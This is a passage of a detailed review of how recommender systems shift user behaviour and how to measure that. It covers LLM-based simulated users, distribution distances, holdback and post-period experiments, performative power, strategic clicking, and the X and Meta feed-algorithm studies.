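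The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment, which gives far stronger validation than a simulation can. The experiment had eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of others. The actual shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the shifts the model predicted.

The validation supports the model's predictions about substitution, meaning what people watch instead when a title becomes less prominent. It does not establish that the model can predict how a policy would change their tastes over a year. Zielnicki and colleagues use the model to estimate what recommendations are worth to Netflix, and calculate that a random recommender would reduce engagement by 16%. The figure is modest partly because viewers would still have considerable control over what they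 watched, through search and their "continue watching" row.

Other simulations start from real data but specify behaviour by hand. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers as its starting point. The simulated customers then either take a recommendation, with a fixed probability, or choose from a set of 40% popular items, 40% items they have bought before and 20% unfamiliar ones. Such a model is useful for comparing algorithms under stated assumptions, but its results can depend on those assumptions. The paper cites earlier work in which a different model of choice significantly altered the predicted effect on diversity.

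### Language models as simulated users

Many researchers now use language models as the simulated users. A language model can read a page of products and decide what to click, so researchers don't have to write a formula for how users choose. Its behaviour still has to match that of real people, and by default it often does not. Simulated users tend to accept most film recommendations, while real users reject nearly half, according to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback and that more capable models were not reliably more faithful to human behaviour.

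Designers often give a simulated user's persona one trait for what she likes and another for how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that the browsing trait also affected what simulated users liked, which distorted evaluations based on their satisfaction. In a forecast of preference shifts, an error like this could be mistaken for an effect of the recommender.

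Training on real behaviour helps language models simulate users. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on records of human shopping sessions, including comparisons between what people did and what they might have done instead. The model predicted a shopper's exact next action about 52% of the time, compared with 8 to 22% for general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, that were only prompted to act as shoppers. It also tracked the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, measured by the number of pages people visited, better than rival simulators did.

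A later comparison was much less favourable. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) took two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had already tested on real customers and ran both on several simulators. They divided the simulated difference in click rate by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1. Their own simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, scored 0.71. Three other trained simulators scored between 0.16 and 0.30, and AlignUSER scored 0.02, although Zhao and colleagues had rebuilt it on a smaller model than the original. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6, without special training, overestimated the difference, scoring 1.58 and 2.15. Every simulator gave the higher click rate to the policy that had the higher rate with real customers, though AlignUSER barely did, but the simulated differences varied by a factor of about 100. Because the comparison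 covered only one pair of policies, it is weak evidence of how often a simulator would pick the wrong one.

These checks concern clicks and page visits, but a forecast of preference shifts depends on how simulated users change. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, argue that most users simulated with language models imitate short-term responses but don't capture fatigue, mood or shifting preferences. They give their simulated users hidden states to represent these and fit them to real logs, which makes their approach closer to that of Carroll and colleagues. Over the periods tested, their simulated users behaved more like real users than prompted models did.

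*SimUSER* (2025) tested whether simulated users' tastes change with what they see. Fifty language-model users saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. People also come to like what they see often, so the direction of the change is right. But the experiment had no human group for comparing the size or speed of the change, and the paper calls for further validation. A language model whose record is full of horror films may rate horror highly just because the record describes a horror fan.

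Some evidence also suggests that language models' interests do not drift by themselves as people's do. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a forum whose users are AI agents. Recommenders on human platforms predict less well as their training data ages, but a time gap between training and test data made no such difference on Moltbook, where personalisation also mattered much less. Those agents were not trying to imitate people, so the result may not carry over to purpose-built simulators. If it does, a simulated user shown a random feed would change too little, and the natural preference shifts estimated from it would be wrong.

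## How is a shift in user behaviour measured and traced to the system?

Once a recommender is running, its operator can measure how far behaviour has shifted by comparing how users respond at two dates. Working out how much of the shift the system caused requires more evidence, usually from a second group of users who did not get the same system.

### How far behaviour has moved

Suppose a news site sorts its political stories into mild, partisan and extreme. In January, 60% of clicks go to mild stories, 20% to partisan ones and 20% to extreme ones. By June, mild stories get 40%. The other 20 points have gone to partisan stories, extreme ones or both.

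KL divergence, which Krueger and colleagues used to track the audience of their simulated site, is about 0.12 in both cases. It compares each category's new share with its old one, without accounting for what the categories are. Because it uses ratios, a rise from 1% to 5% counts for more than a rise from 41% to 45%. It also becomes infinite if a category with no clicks in January has some in June, and its value depends on which month is the reference.

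Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It takes the KL divergence of each month from the average of the two months, then averages the results. The order of the months doesn't matter, and the value never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Here it is 0.027, again in both cases.

Wasserstein distance does distinguish the two cases. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. If neighbouring categories are one step apart, the distance is 0.2 when the clicks went to partisan stories and 0.4 when they went to extreme ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it to define how sensitive a population is to a model. They call a population ε-sensitive if the distance between the data that any two models produce is at most ε times the difference between the models' parameters. The drawback is that someone must decide how far apart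 the categories are, which is easy for degrees of extremity and much harder for gossip, sport and cookery.

Two samples from the same group of users will always differ slightly, so a distance above zero is not evidence of change by itself. An operator can estimate how much distance comes from noise by splitting one month's users at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

In a very large sample, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Suppose two groups of a million readers each see one story, and 40% of one group and 40.2% of the other click on it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 250 tries, so it is statistically significant, but it amounts to two readers in every thousand. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers,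 which was large enough to detect a 0.21% rise in the number of days on which people played anything. For scale, the paper compares this with an estimated 4% fall if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm that was standard ten years ago. Significance tests don't provide such a comparison, so anyone who reports a shift has to find one.

### Who uses the system and how they respond

An average can rise because the audience has changed, because people's responses have changed, or both. In this invented example, type A users seldom click on stories written to provoke outrage, and type B users often do:

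| | Share of users before | Click rate before | Share of users after | Click rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Type B | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 100% | 51% |

The average has risen by 11 points. With the old click rates and the new shares, the average would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%, so 8 of the 11 points are covariate shift, a change in who uses the system. The other 3 points are concept shift, which comes from a 10-point rise in the click rate of type A users, who are now 30% of all users.

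This split depends on the order of the steps. If the click rates change first, while type A is still half the audience, the change in responses contributes 5 points and the change in audience contributes 6. Either order is valid, but an operator comparing several months has to use the same one throughout.

The split also depends on how finely the operator sorts users. Type A's average of 20% might have combined one half who clicked 10% of the time with another who clicked 30%. If the first half left, type A's click rate would rise to 30% without anyone responding differently, and the decomposition would misclassify their departure as a change in taste. Tracking the same individuals between dates avoids this error, at least for those who stay.

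### Comparing with a holdback

A holdback is a randomly chosen group that the operator keeps on an older or simpler system while everyone else gets the current one. Because the choice is random, the groups start out alike on average. Suppose the click rate on outrage stories rose from 40% to 51% among users of the current system and from 40% to 43% in the holdback. Then 3 of the 11 points would have happened anyway, and the other 8 are attributable to the system.

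The change in audience also came to 8 points by coincidence. To combine the two calculations, the operator has to decompose the holdback's rise too. If responses in the holdback stayed the same and type B grew to 57.5% of its remaining users, all 3 points of that rise came from the audience. The system would then have caused 5 of the 8 points of covariate shift and all 3 points of concept shift.

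Without a holdback, the operator would have to rule out many other causes. Demand changes with the seasons, elections draw people to political news, and users grow older. The catalogue also changes. A hit crime series can lead millions of people to watch more crime drama, which might look like a new taste for crime in a before-and-after comparison. Titles come and go so quickly on Netflix that Aridor and colleagues could not use viewing shares from before their experiment as a baseline. Instead, they sorted titles by their popularity across both groups during the experiment, then checked that sorting by the control group's viewing alone gave the same pattern.

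A holdback controls for all of these because both groups experience the same season and news and choose from the same catalogue. If an election raises clicks on outrage-provoking content more under the current system than under the old one, the extra clicks count as an effect of the system, as they should.

A holdback measures the difference between two systems, which may be much smaller than the effect of having a recommender at all. In the Netflix experiment, the control group kept the recommender as it stood in February 2025, while the other group received every update released over the next 60 days. If the old and new versions both push people towards the same kind of programme, the comparison will not detect that shared effect.

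### A changed feed or a changed person

The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the system has learned tastes people already had. A holdback can't exclude it, because the system would still have caused the extra clicks, by changing the feed rather than the users' tastes.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a possible case of a system changing its users. A large short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. In a randomised experiment, users who got the campaign increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

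Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. These users had few chances to click on it, so the system had too little evidence to correct itself. When the campaign showed them celebrity videos, they responded, and the system kept recommending related videos afterwards. On this account, the recommender learned about tastes the users already had. However, a week of celebrity videos could also have given people a taste for celebrities, and total use would have risen in either case. The researchers point to changes in the content of the feed and to differences between users who had previously seen more and less celebrity content. This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't rule out some change in taste.

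In the outrage example, too, type A's click rate may have risen from 20% to 30% because these users became keener on outrage, or because the system learned which outrage stories each of them already cared about. An operator can separate the two by showing both groups the same stories in the same order, instead of letting the recommender choose. Suppose these stories are typical of what the holdback had been seeing. If type A users in both groups click on 20% of the outrage stories, the users haven't changed, and the system had become better at choosing for them. If the rate is 30% among those who had the current system and 20% in the holdback, the users have changed. If the rates are 24% and 20%, roughly 4 points of the 10-point rise come from changes in the users and 6 from better selection.

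The set should be small, because the content in it could also change users' behaviour. It also misses anyone who has left, so it cannot show whether the system drove away the people it affected most. Inserting random videos into ordinary feeds, as in the KuaiRand logs, comes close to such a test, because every viewer's inserted videos are drawn at random from the same pool.

### How control groups go wrong

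Sixty days is long for an online experiment, but tastes usually take longer to change. If Facebook had stopped its experiment with fewer quality checks after a month, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Operators also have a reason to keep holdbacks short and small, since the people in them miss every improvement.

Users also influence one another. Someone in the holdback still sees posts her friends have liked, and they may tell her about popular videos. If the new system changes her friends, it partly changes her too, so the gap between the groups understates its effect. Assigning whole countries to one system or the other limits these spillovers, but comparing a few dozen countries is much less precise than comparing several million people.

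Users who never meet can still affect each other through the data that algorithms share. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment by Brennan and colleagues in which a large platform recommended more recently published content to one group. Both that group and the control group consumed more of it, although the control group's algorithm had not changed and the experiment had assigned whole countries to each group to limit the influence of friends. The two algorithms were learning from a shared pool of data, which now contained many more clicks on recent content. In the outrage example, if 1 of the holdback's 3 points had come from shared data, the system's true effect would be 9 points instead of 8.

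Freezing the holdback's algorithm doesn't necessarily stop the other group's behaviour from affecting its recommendations. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes shared training data from shared behavioural features, the running summaries of users and items that a model uses to make recommendations. If clicks from both groups keep updating these summaries, the model's recommendations will change even without retraining.

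Sharing data between the algorithms being compared can even reverse the result of an experiment. Suppose a greedy algorithm always shows the kind of story with the best click rate so far, while a cautious one occasionally tries the others. On its own, the greedy algorithm may settle on an inferior kind of story after a few unlucky clicks and never correct the mistake. In an experiment with pooled data, it learns from the cautious algorithm's trials without losing any clicks on them, so it gets the higher score. When the operator then deploys it to everyone, the trials stop and it performs worse than the algorithm it replaced. Li and colleagues prove, for simple algorithms of this type, that the experiment favours the worse algorithm if that algorithm explores too little, but still favours the better one if the worse algorithm explores too much.

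They also propose a warning sign for operators expanding an experiment. If performance across both groups falls as more users move to the apparent winner, that option is probably the worse one.

An operator could keep the two groups' data apart, but each algorithm would then learn from less data, and the operator would have to train and store two copies of everything. It could instead switch all users back and forth between the systems, but people carry what they learned under one system into the next period, and the season or the news may change between periods. The carry-over is a serious flaw in a study of lasting changes in taste, because it is what the study is meant to measure.

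### Experiments without the platform

Outsiders usually cannot set up a holdback, but they can sometimes find a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide similar cases almost at random. Hardt and colleagues use one from search advertising. The search engine scores each advertisement and places the highest-scoring one first. Two advertisements with nearly equal scores are about equally attractive, so a jump in clicks when one overtakes the other is an effect of position. Hardt and colleagues draw on a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which estimated this effect at 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21% of the click rate in the second slot. The estimate applies to near-ties, and the effect could be larger or smaller when the scores are further apart.

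Researchers can also run their own experiment on a platform's users without the platform's help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the user saw them. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the researchers combined this with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss of clicks reached 66%.

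The researchers point out that the rearrangement would have had no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks. But people's preferences didn't necessarily change, since they would presumably have gone back to the original first result if it had returned to the top.

Asking people why they clicked is a poor substitute for such experiments. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that a post's rank on Reddit's popular feed strongly affected whether participants chose it, but they rarely gave rank as a reason.

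### How much a firm could move people

These experiments estimate performative power, the average change per user under whichever available action would change users most. Hardt and colleagues write it as

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ_u E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here f is an action the firm could take, such as a new ranking rule, and N is the number of users. z(u) is user u's data now, z_f(u) is what it would be after the action, dist is a chosen measure of the difference between the two, and E is the average over random outcomes.

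Suppose the data is the number of minutes a day each reader spends on outrage stories, and the site is considering two new rankings. One would add 30 minutes for a tenth of readers and not affect the rest, an average change of 3 minutes. The other would cut every reader's time by 5 minutes. If these are the only actions available, the site's performative power is 5 minutes, the larger of the two average changes.

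The example also shows that performative power measures capacity, not harm. The site may never use either ranking, and the ranking that determines the figure might benefit readers. A distance has no sign, so a cut in outrage counts as much as an equal increase. Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as "potential for harm to users" and suggest that regulators use it to decide which markets to investigate. To measure actual harm, an investigator would have to choose data and a distance that reflect users' interests, restrict the actions to those the firm really takes, and justify those choices.

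The formula takes a maximum, so the search experiments give only a lower bound on power, and even that holds only if one user's results don't affect another's clicks. Group data can also understate power because individual changes can cancel out. Suppose half of a site's readers go from 10 minutes of outrage to none, and the other half go from none to 10. Each reader has changed by 10 minutes, but the distribution for the whole site is the same, so every distance between the before and after distributions is zero. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions never exceeds the average change per person, but it can be much smaller.

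Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering users, compared with fitting its model to people as they are. In their theoretical market, a firm has more power if it can personalise decisions, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because users can switch. Real platforms are seldom perfect substitutes, because a user who leaves may lose her contacts and history.

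### Users who train their feeds

A change in clicks can come from a change in the feed, a change in the person, or the person's attempt to influence what they will see next by clicking or not clicking.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used their own music player to test whether people behave differently depending on what they are told about a recommendation algorithm. They analysed 657 people, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same pool, so their behaviour did not affect the recommendations. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second.

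The researchers also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They also made more use of player controls that the instructions had not mentioned, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many similar ones.

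Users' beliefs about the algorithm affect the fixed-set test. Cen and colleagues gave everyone the equivalent of a fixed set, and people still behaved differently depending on what they believed. If a platform announces that likes now matter more, users may like more posts without enjoying them more. A tester should therefore tell both groups the same thing about how their responses will be used, ideally that they will not affect future recommendations. Users may still bring habits from real platforms to the test.

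Strategic clicking seems to be common. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users in the United States in May 2025. Sixty-eight said they had deliberately interacted with something to influence their own recommendations, and 62 said they had deliberately held back. More surprisingly, 32 said they had done one or the other to influence what other people saw. Most of those who interacted for this reason wanted to promote sources they liked or supported, and some of those who held back were trying not to spread content they thought harmful. The sample was small, and the survey covered only whether people had ever done these things, so it doesn't show what share of clicks is strategic.

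Fedorova and colleagues also model what happens when many users do this together. In the model, a recommender with limited data learns the tastes of a mainstream majority but misses those of a minority, who get popular items they don't much want. If enough of the majority deliberately interact with a niche item, the recommender learns the minority's tastes and serves them better, and engagement rises. The boost has to be large enough for the system to detect, but not so large that it infers that the majority like the niche too. In the logs, the majority would appear to have acquired a new interest, although their tastes had not changed.

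Other users may click less to protect their original views. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a person whose opinion moves towards each item she clicks on and drifts back towards her original view when she doesn't click. She clicks less whenever she notices that her opinion has strayed too far. With weights chosen for illustration, a user who starts at 0 and clicks on everything in a feed of items at 1 ends up at about 0.29. If she instead halves her chance of clicking each time she is 0.2 or more from where she began, every click triggers another cut, and she eventually almost stops clicking. She gives up some enjoyment, so this is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her original view.

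An operator looking at her clicks would think she was losing interest in a topic, when she is avoiding its influence. The model assumes she can tell how far her opinion has moved, which is a strong assumption because people don't notice how much a post's rank affects their choices.

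## Does the change remain when the system is switched off?

While two groups of users have different systems, they may behave differently only because their feeds differ. If the operator then gives both groups the same system and the difference in behaviour remains, the cause may lie in the users themselves, in what they have set up, such as the accounts they follow, or in the data the system has stored about them.

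Suppose a news site gives half of its readers a personalised feed for three months, while the other half see the latest stories from the outlets they follow. Then everyone gets the personalised feed. Outrage stories make up 30% of clicks among readers who had it all along and 20% among those who have just received it. When the site erases everyone's click history, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, so 3 points came from stored data. When it then shows both groups the same small set of stories, the gap shrinks to 3 points. That 4-point drop was due to the outlets readers had chosen to follow, and the remaining 3 points are due to changes in the readers themselves.

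Outsiders cannot erase a platform's records, but they can put both groups on a chronological feed, which ignores click histories. They can also survey people's opinions away from the platform.

A gap that comes from stored data isn't evidence that people have changed. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use stayed high for weeks after the campaign, but this may have been because the recommender was still using data from the campaign. Settings people chose, such as which outlets they follow, can also prolong a change in their opinions. A reader who still follows an outrage outlet keeps seeing its stories, and her opinions may last only because of that exposure.

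Departures can produce a lasting gap too, so the operator should check how many people from each group are still there.

### The post-period test

Google's search advertising team developed a test of this kind to find out whether people learn to ignore ads (ads blindness) or to pay them more attention (ads sightedness). Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running a long experiment is not enough. Suppose version A of a search page shows three ads and version B shows five. People will probably click on a smaller share of the ads in version B from the first day, because the extra ads are less relevant. Learned blindness would slowly widen the gap, but the immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the page. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically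 impossible" to correct for that variation with statistical models.

They changed the design of the experiment instead. In a pre-period, both groups get version A, to check that they start out alike. One group then gets version B, usually for about three months. In the post-period, both groups get version A again, so apart from chance, any difference in their behaviour comes from what they experienced earlier. If people who had five ads now click on 9% of the ads they see, and the others click on 10%, three months of extra ads have made people a tenth less likely to click.

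The drawback is that the operator gets no result until the treatment has ended. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another experiment. Each day, it gives version B to a new random selection of browsers from a large pool that otherwise gets version A. These browsers and the long-term group see the same version that day, but the long-term group has had it for weeks. The difference in behaviour between the two groups measures how much the long-term group has learned so far.

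The team used this comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve:

L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−λt))

Here L(t) is the change after t days, L∞ is the change once it has levelled off, and λ is the learning rate, which was about the same for all ten. If half of the eventual change appeared in the first 30 days, a two-week experiment would measure about 28% of it and a 90-day experiment about 88%.

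The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the learning to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, measured by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Based on the results, Google changed its rule for ranking ads in 2011 and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

Google identified users by cookies, small files that mark a browser, so anyone who deleted theirs dropped out of the comparison. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that the results were a quirk of long-lived cookies, because ad quality reliably predicted the effects and there is no obvious reason why it should predict a fault in the cookies. They also found that the size of the effect depended on the dose, as one would expect if users were really learning.

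If a gap between the groups remains after the system is switched off, past treatment caused it, but the gap could come from users' habits or from what they set up during the treatment. People set up very little on a search page, so a gap there most likely comes from habits. Social networks are harder to interpret because users choose whom to follow, and those choices remain after the treatment ends.

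### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited active users in the United States through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

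Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. Within each group, they compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the feed they started with.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. P is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, and researchers usually call an effect significant if P is below 0.05.

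| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (P = 0.014) | −0.06 (P = 0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (P = 0.016) | +0.04 (P = 0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (P = 0.026) | 0.00 (P = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (P = 0.007) | +0.01 (P = 0.773) |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 (P = 0.004) | +0.02 (P = 0.453) |
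| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (P = 0.824) | 0.00 (P = 0.883) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 (P = 0.015) | +0.01 (P = 0.854) |

Switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

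Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. Political activists supplied 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27.3% in the algorithmic ones. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones.

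Gauthier and colleagues also used these data to identify one lasting change. At the end of the experiment, they compared the contents of people's chronological feeds, including those of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm. A chronological feed depends only on whom someone follows and what those accounts post. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm had 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed, a rise of 60%. This gap did not exist before the experiment. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the size is uncertain, but this change would clearly remain if the algorithm were switched off.

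The evidence that opinions persist is less direct, because no participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. Nature Asia inferred that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed" from the difference between the two switches. Researchers could test this directly by returning everyone to the chronological feed after seven weeks and surveying them again some months later. Until someone does this, it is unknown whether the effect lasts, grows or fades, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

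### How a switch-off experiment can miss an effect

Suppose that several weeks on an algorithmic feed permanently shift people's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. A researcher recruits people who have used the algorithm for years and switches it off for half of them. Both halves have already shifted by 0.12, so the gap between them is zero. She would get the same result if the algorithm had never influenced anyone. To see the effect, she would have to switch the algorithm on for people it had not yet changed.

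Gauthier and colleagues think something like this happened on X. People follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and they keep seeing posts from those accounts after they switch the algorithm off. The researchers suggest that this may also explain why experiments in which people left Facebook altogether had some political effects, since leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow. That fits, though people who leave a platform also gain time and lose contact with friends there, which could contribute to those effects.

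The group that started on the algorithm was three times the size of the other one, so a lack of data does not explain why switching it off didn't reverse the effect. A rough calculation from the P value puts the 95% confidence interval for the combined index at about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been about −0.12, well outside that range.

Self-selection is a more serious alternative. The algorithm was the default, so the 24% who used the chronological feed had chosen it deliberately. They were slightly older, and more likely to have been to college and to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they cannot rule out differences they did not measure. People who like to control what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to an algorithmic one.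 In that case, the algorithm might never have had much effect on the other 76%.

The effects of switching the system on are also modest and imprecise. Several P values are not far below 0.05, and with many outcomes, some are likely to fall below it by chance. This concern applies less to the combined index, which has a P value of 0.004, but its confidence interval is still wide, from 0.04 to 0.21. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

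X has also changed since then. *The Political Effects of Twitter's Feed Algorithm*, a commentary on the study, objects to the study's title because the data describe the platform in 2023. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in 2026 that X had cut its recommendations of anger-provoking posts by a factor of ten. The political effect may therefore differ in direction or size today. The problem with switch-off experiments arises whenever an effect outlasts its cause, whatever the effect's direction or size.

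If an operator creates a holdback by moving long-standing users to an older system, those users bring years of the current system's influence with them. The operator can avoid this by assigning new users to the holdback on the day they join, unless they have already picked up the same influence on another platform.

### The 2020 Meta experiment

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a reverse-chronological feed for three months, and compared them with users who kept the algorithm.

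The Center for Social Media and Politics' summary of the project, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that Facebook users with the chronological feed saw 15.2% more political content, 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. They also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people who kept the algorithm. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

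The experiment only switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it, so we would also expect this result if the algorithm had changed their attitudes earlier and the change had lasted. Many people nevertheless took the result as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on politics. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said at the time that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Possible reasons they mentioned included that three months might be too short and that the platforms had been around for a long time.

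A companion experiment has the same limitation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. According to Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*, the researchers acknowledged that the experiment did not account for the "cumulative effects" of years of use.

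However, the X experiment does not show that Meta's algorithms had a hidden effect. Affective polarisation, one of the main outcomes in the Meta study, did not change on X even when people switched the algorithm on. The asymmetry on X appeared in policy priorities and opinions about current events, which may shift more easily. The simplest reading of both experiments is that a few months of either feed makes little difference to affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues do, though, cite an experiment that did change it by promoting or demoting hostile political posts.

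The algorithm in the Meta experiment was also unusual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds, although the two studies defined untrustworthy news differently and their dates do not match exactly. Researchers who plan to compare a new feed with "the algorithm" therefore need a record of how the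 algorithm worked throughout the experiment.

### Effects that cancel out or reach everyone

Switching a system off can also have opposite effects on different users, and an overall average can hide much of this. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that replaced personalised recommendations with average content from the platform's whole library. Toxic posts became a smaller share of what people viewed if their feeds had contained a lot of them, and a larger share if their feeds had contained few. Researchers should therefore also break down results by what people saw before the switch.

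Other effects reach both the readers who keep the algorithm and those who have it switched off. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. When researchers switch off the algorithm for a few thousand readers, people go on writing posts to suit it because everyone else still has it, so the readers with chronological feeds still see posts that it has helped to shape. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the same limitation of the Meta experiment.

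To study such effects, researchers would have to switch the feed for a whole community, or simulate doing so. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for everyone. Political debate consistently became less segregated in the simulation, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' polarisation when they switched the algorithm off. These findings are compatible because the simulation measured who interacts with whom, while Gauthier and colleagues measured how people feel about the other party. The simulated result depends on how well the model predicts people's reactions to a feed they have not used.

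## Does personalisation narrow what each person consumes?

Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. A researcher has to choose how to measure it before testing whether a recommender reduces it, and the same person's diversity can fall by one measure and rise by another.

### Measures of variety

Most studies start from entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of a person's consumption that goes to topic i. Entropy, H, is zero if everything she reads is on one topic, and highest if all topics have equal shares. The effective number of topics, e^H, is the number of topics with equal shares that would give the same entropy. A reader who divides her clicks equally among five topics has an effective number of 5. If her shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, her entropy is 0.94 and her effective number is about 2.6, although her reading covers four topics.

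Some researchers use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) instead, which is the sum of the squared shares. A higher HHI means less variety. The HHI is 0.52 for the four-topic reader and 0.2 for the five-topic one.

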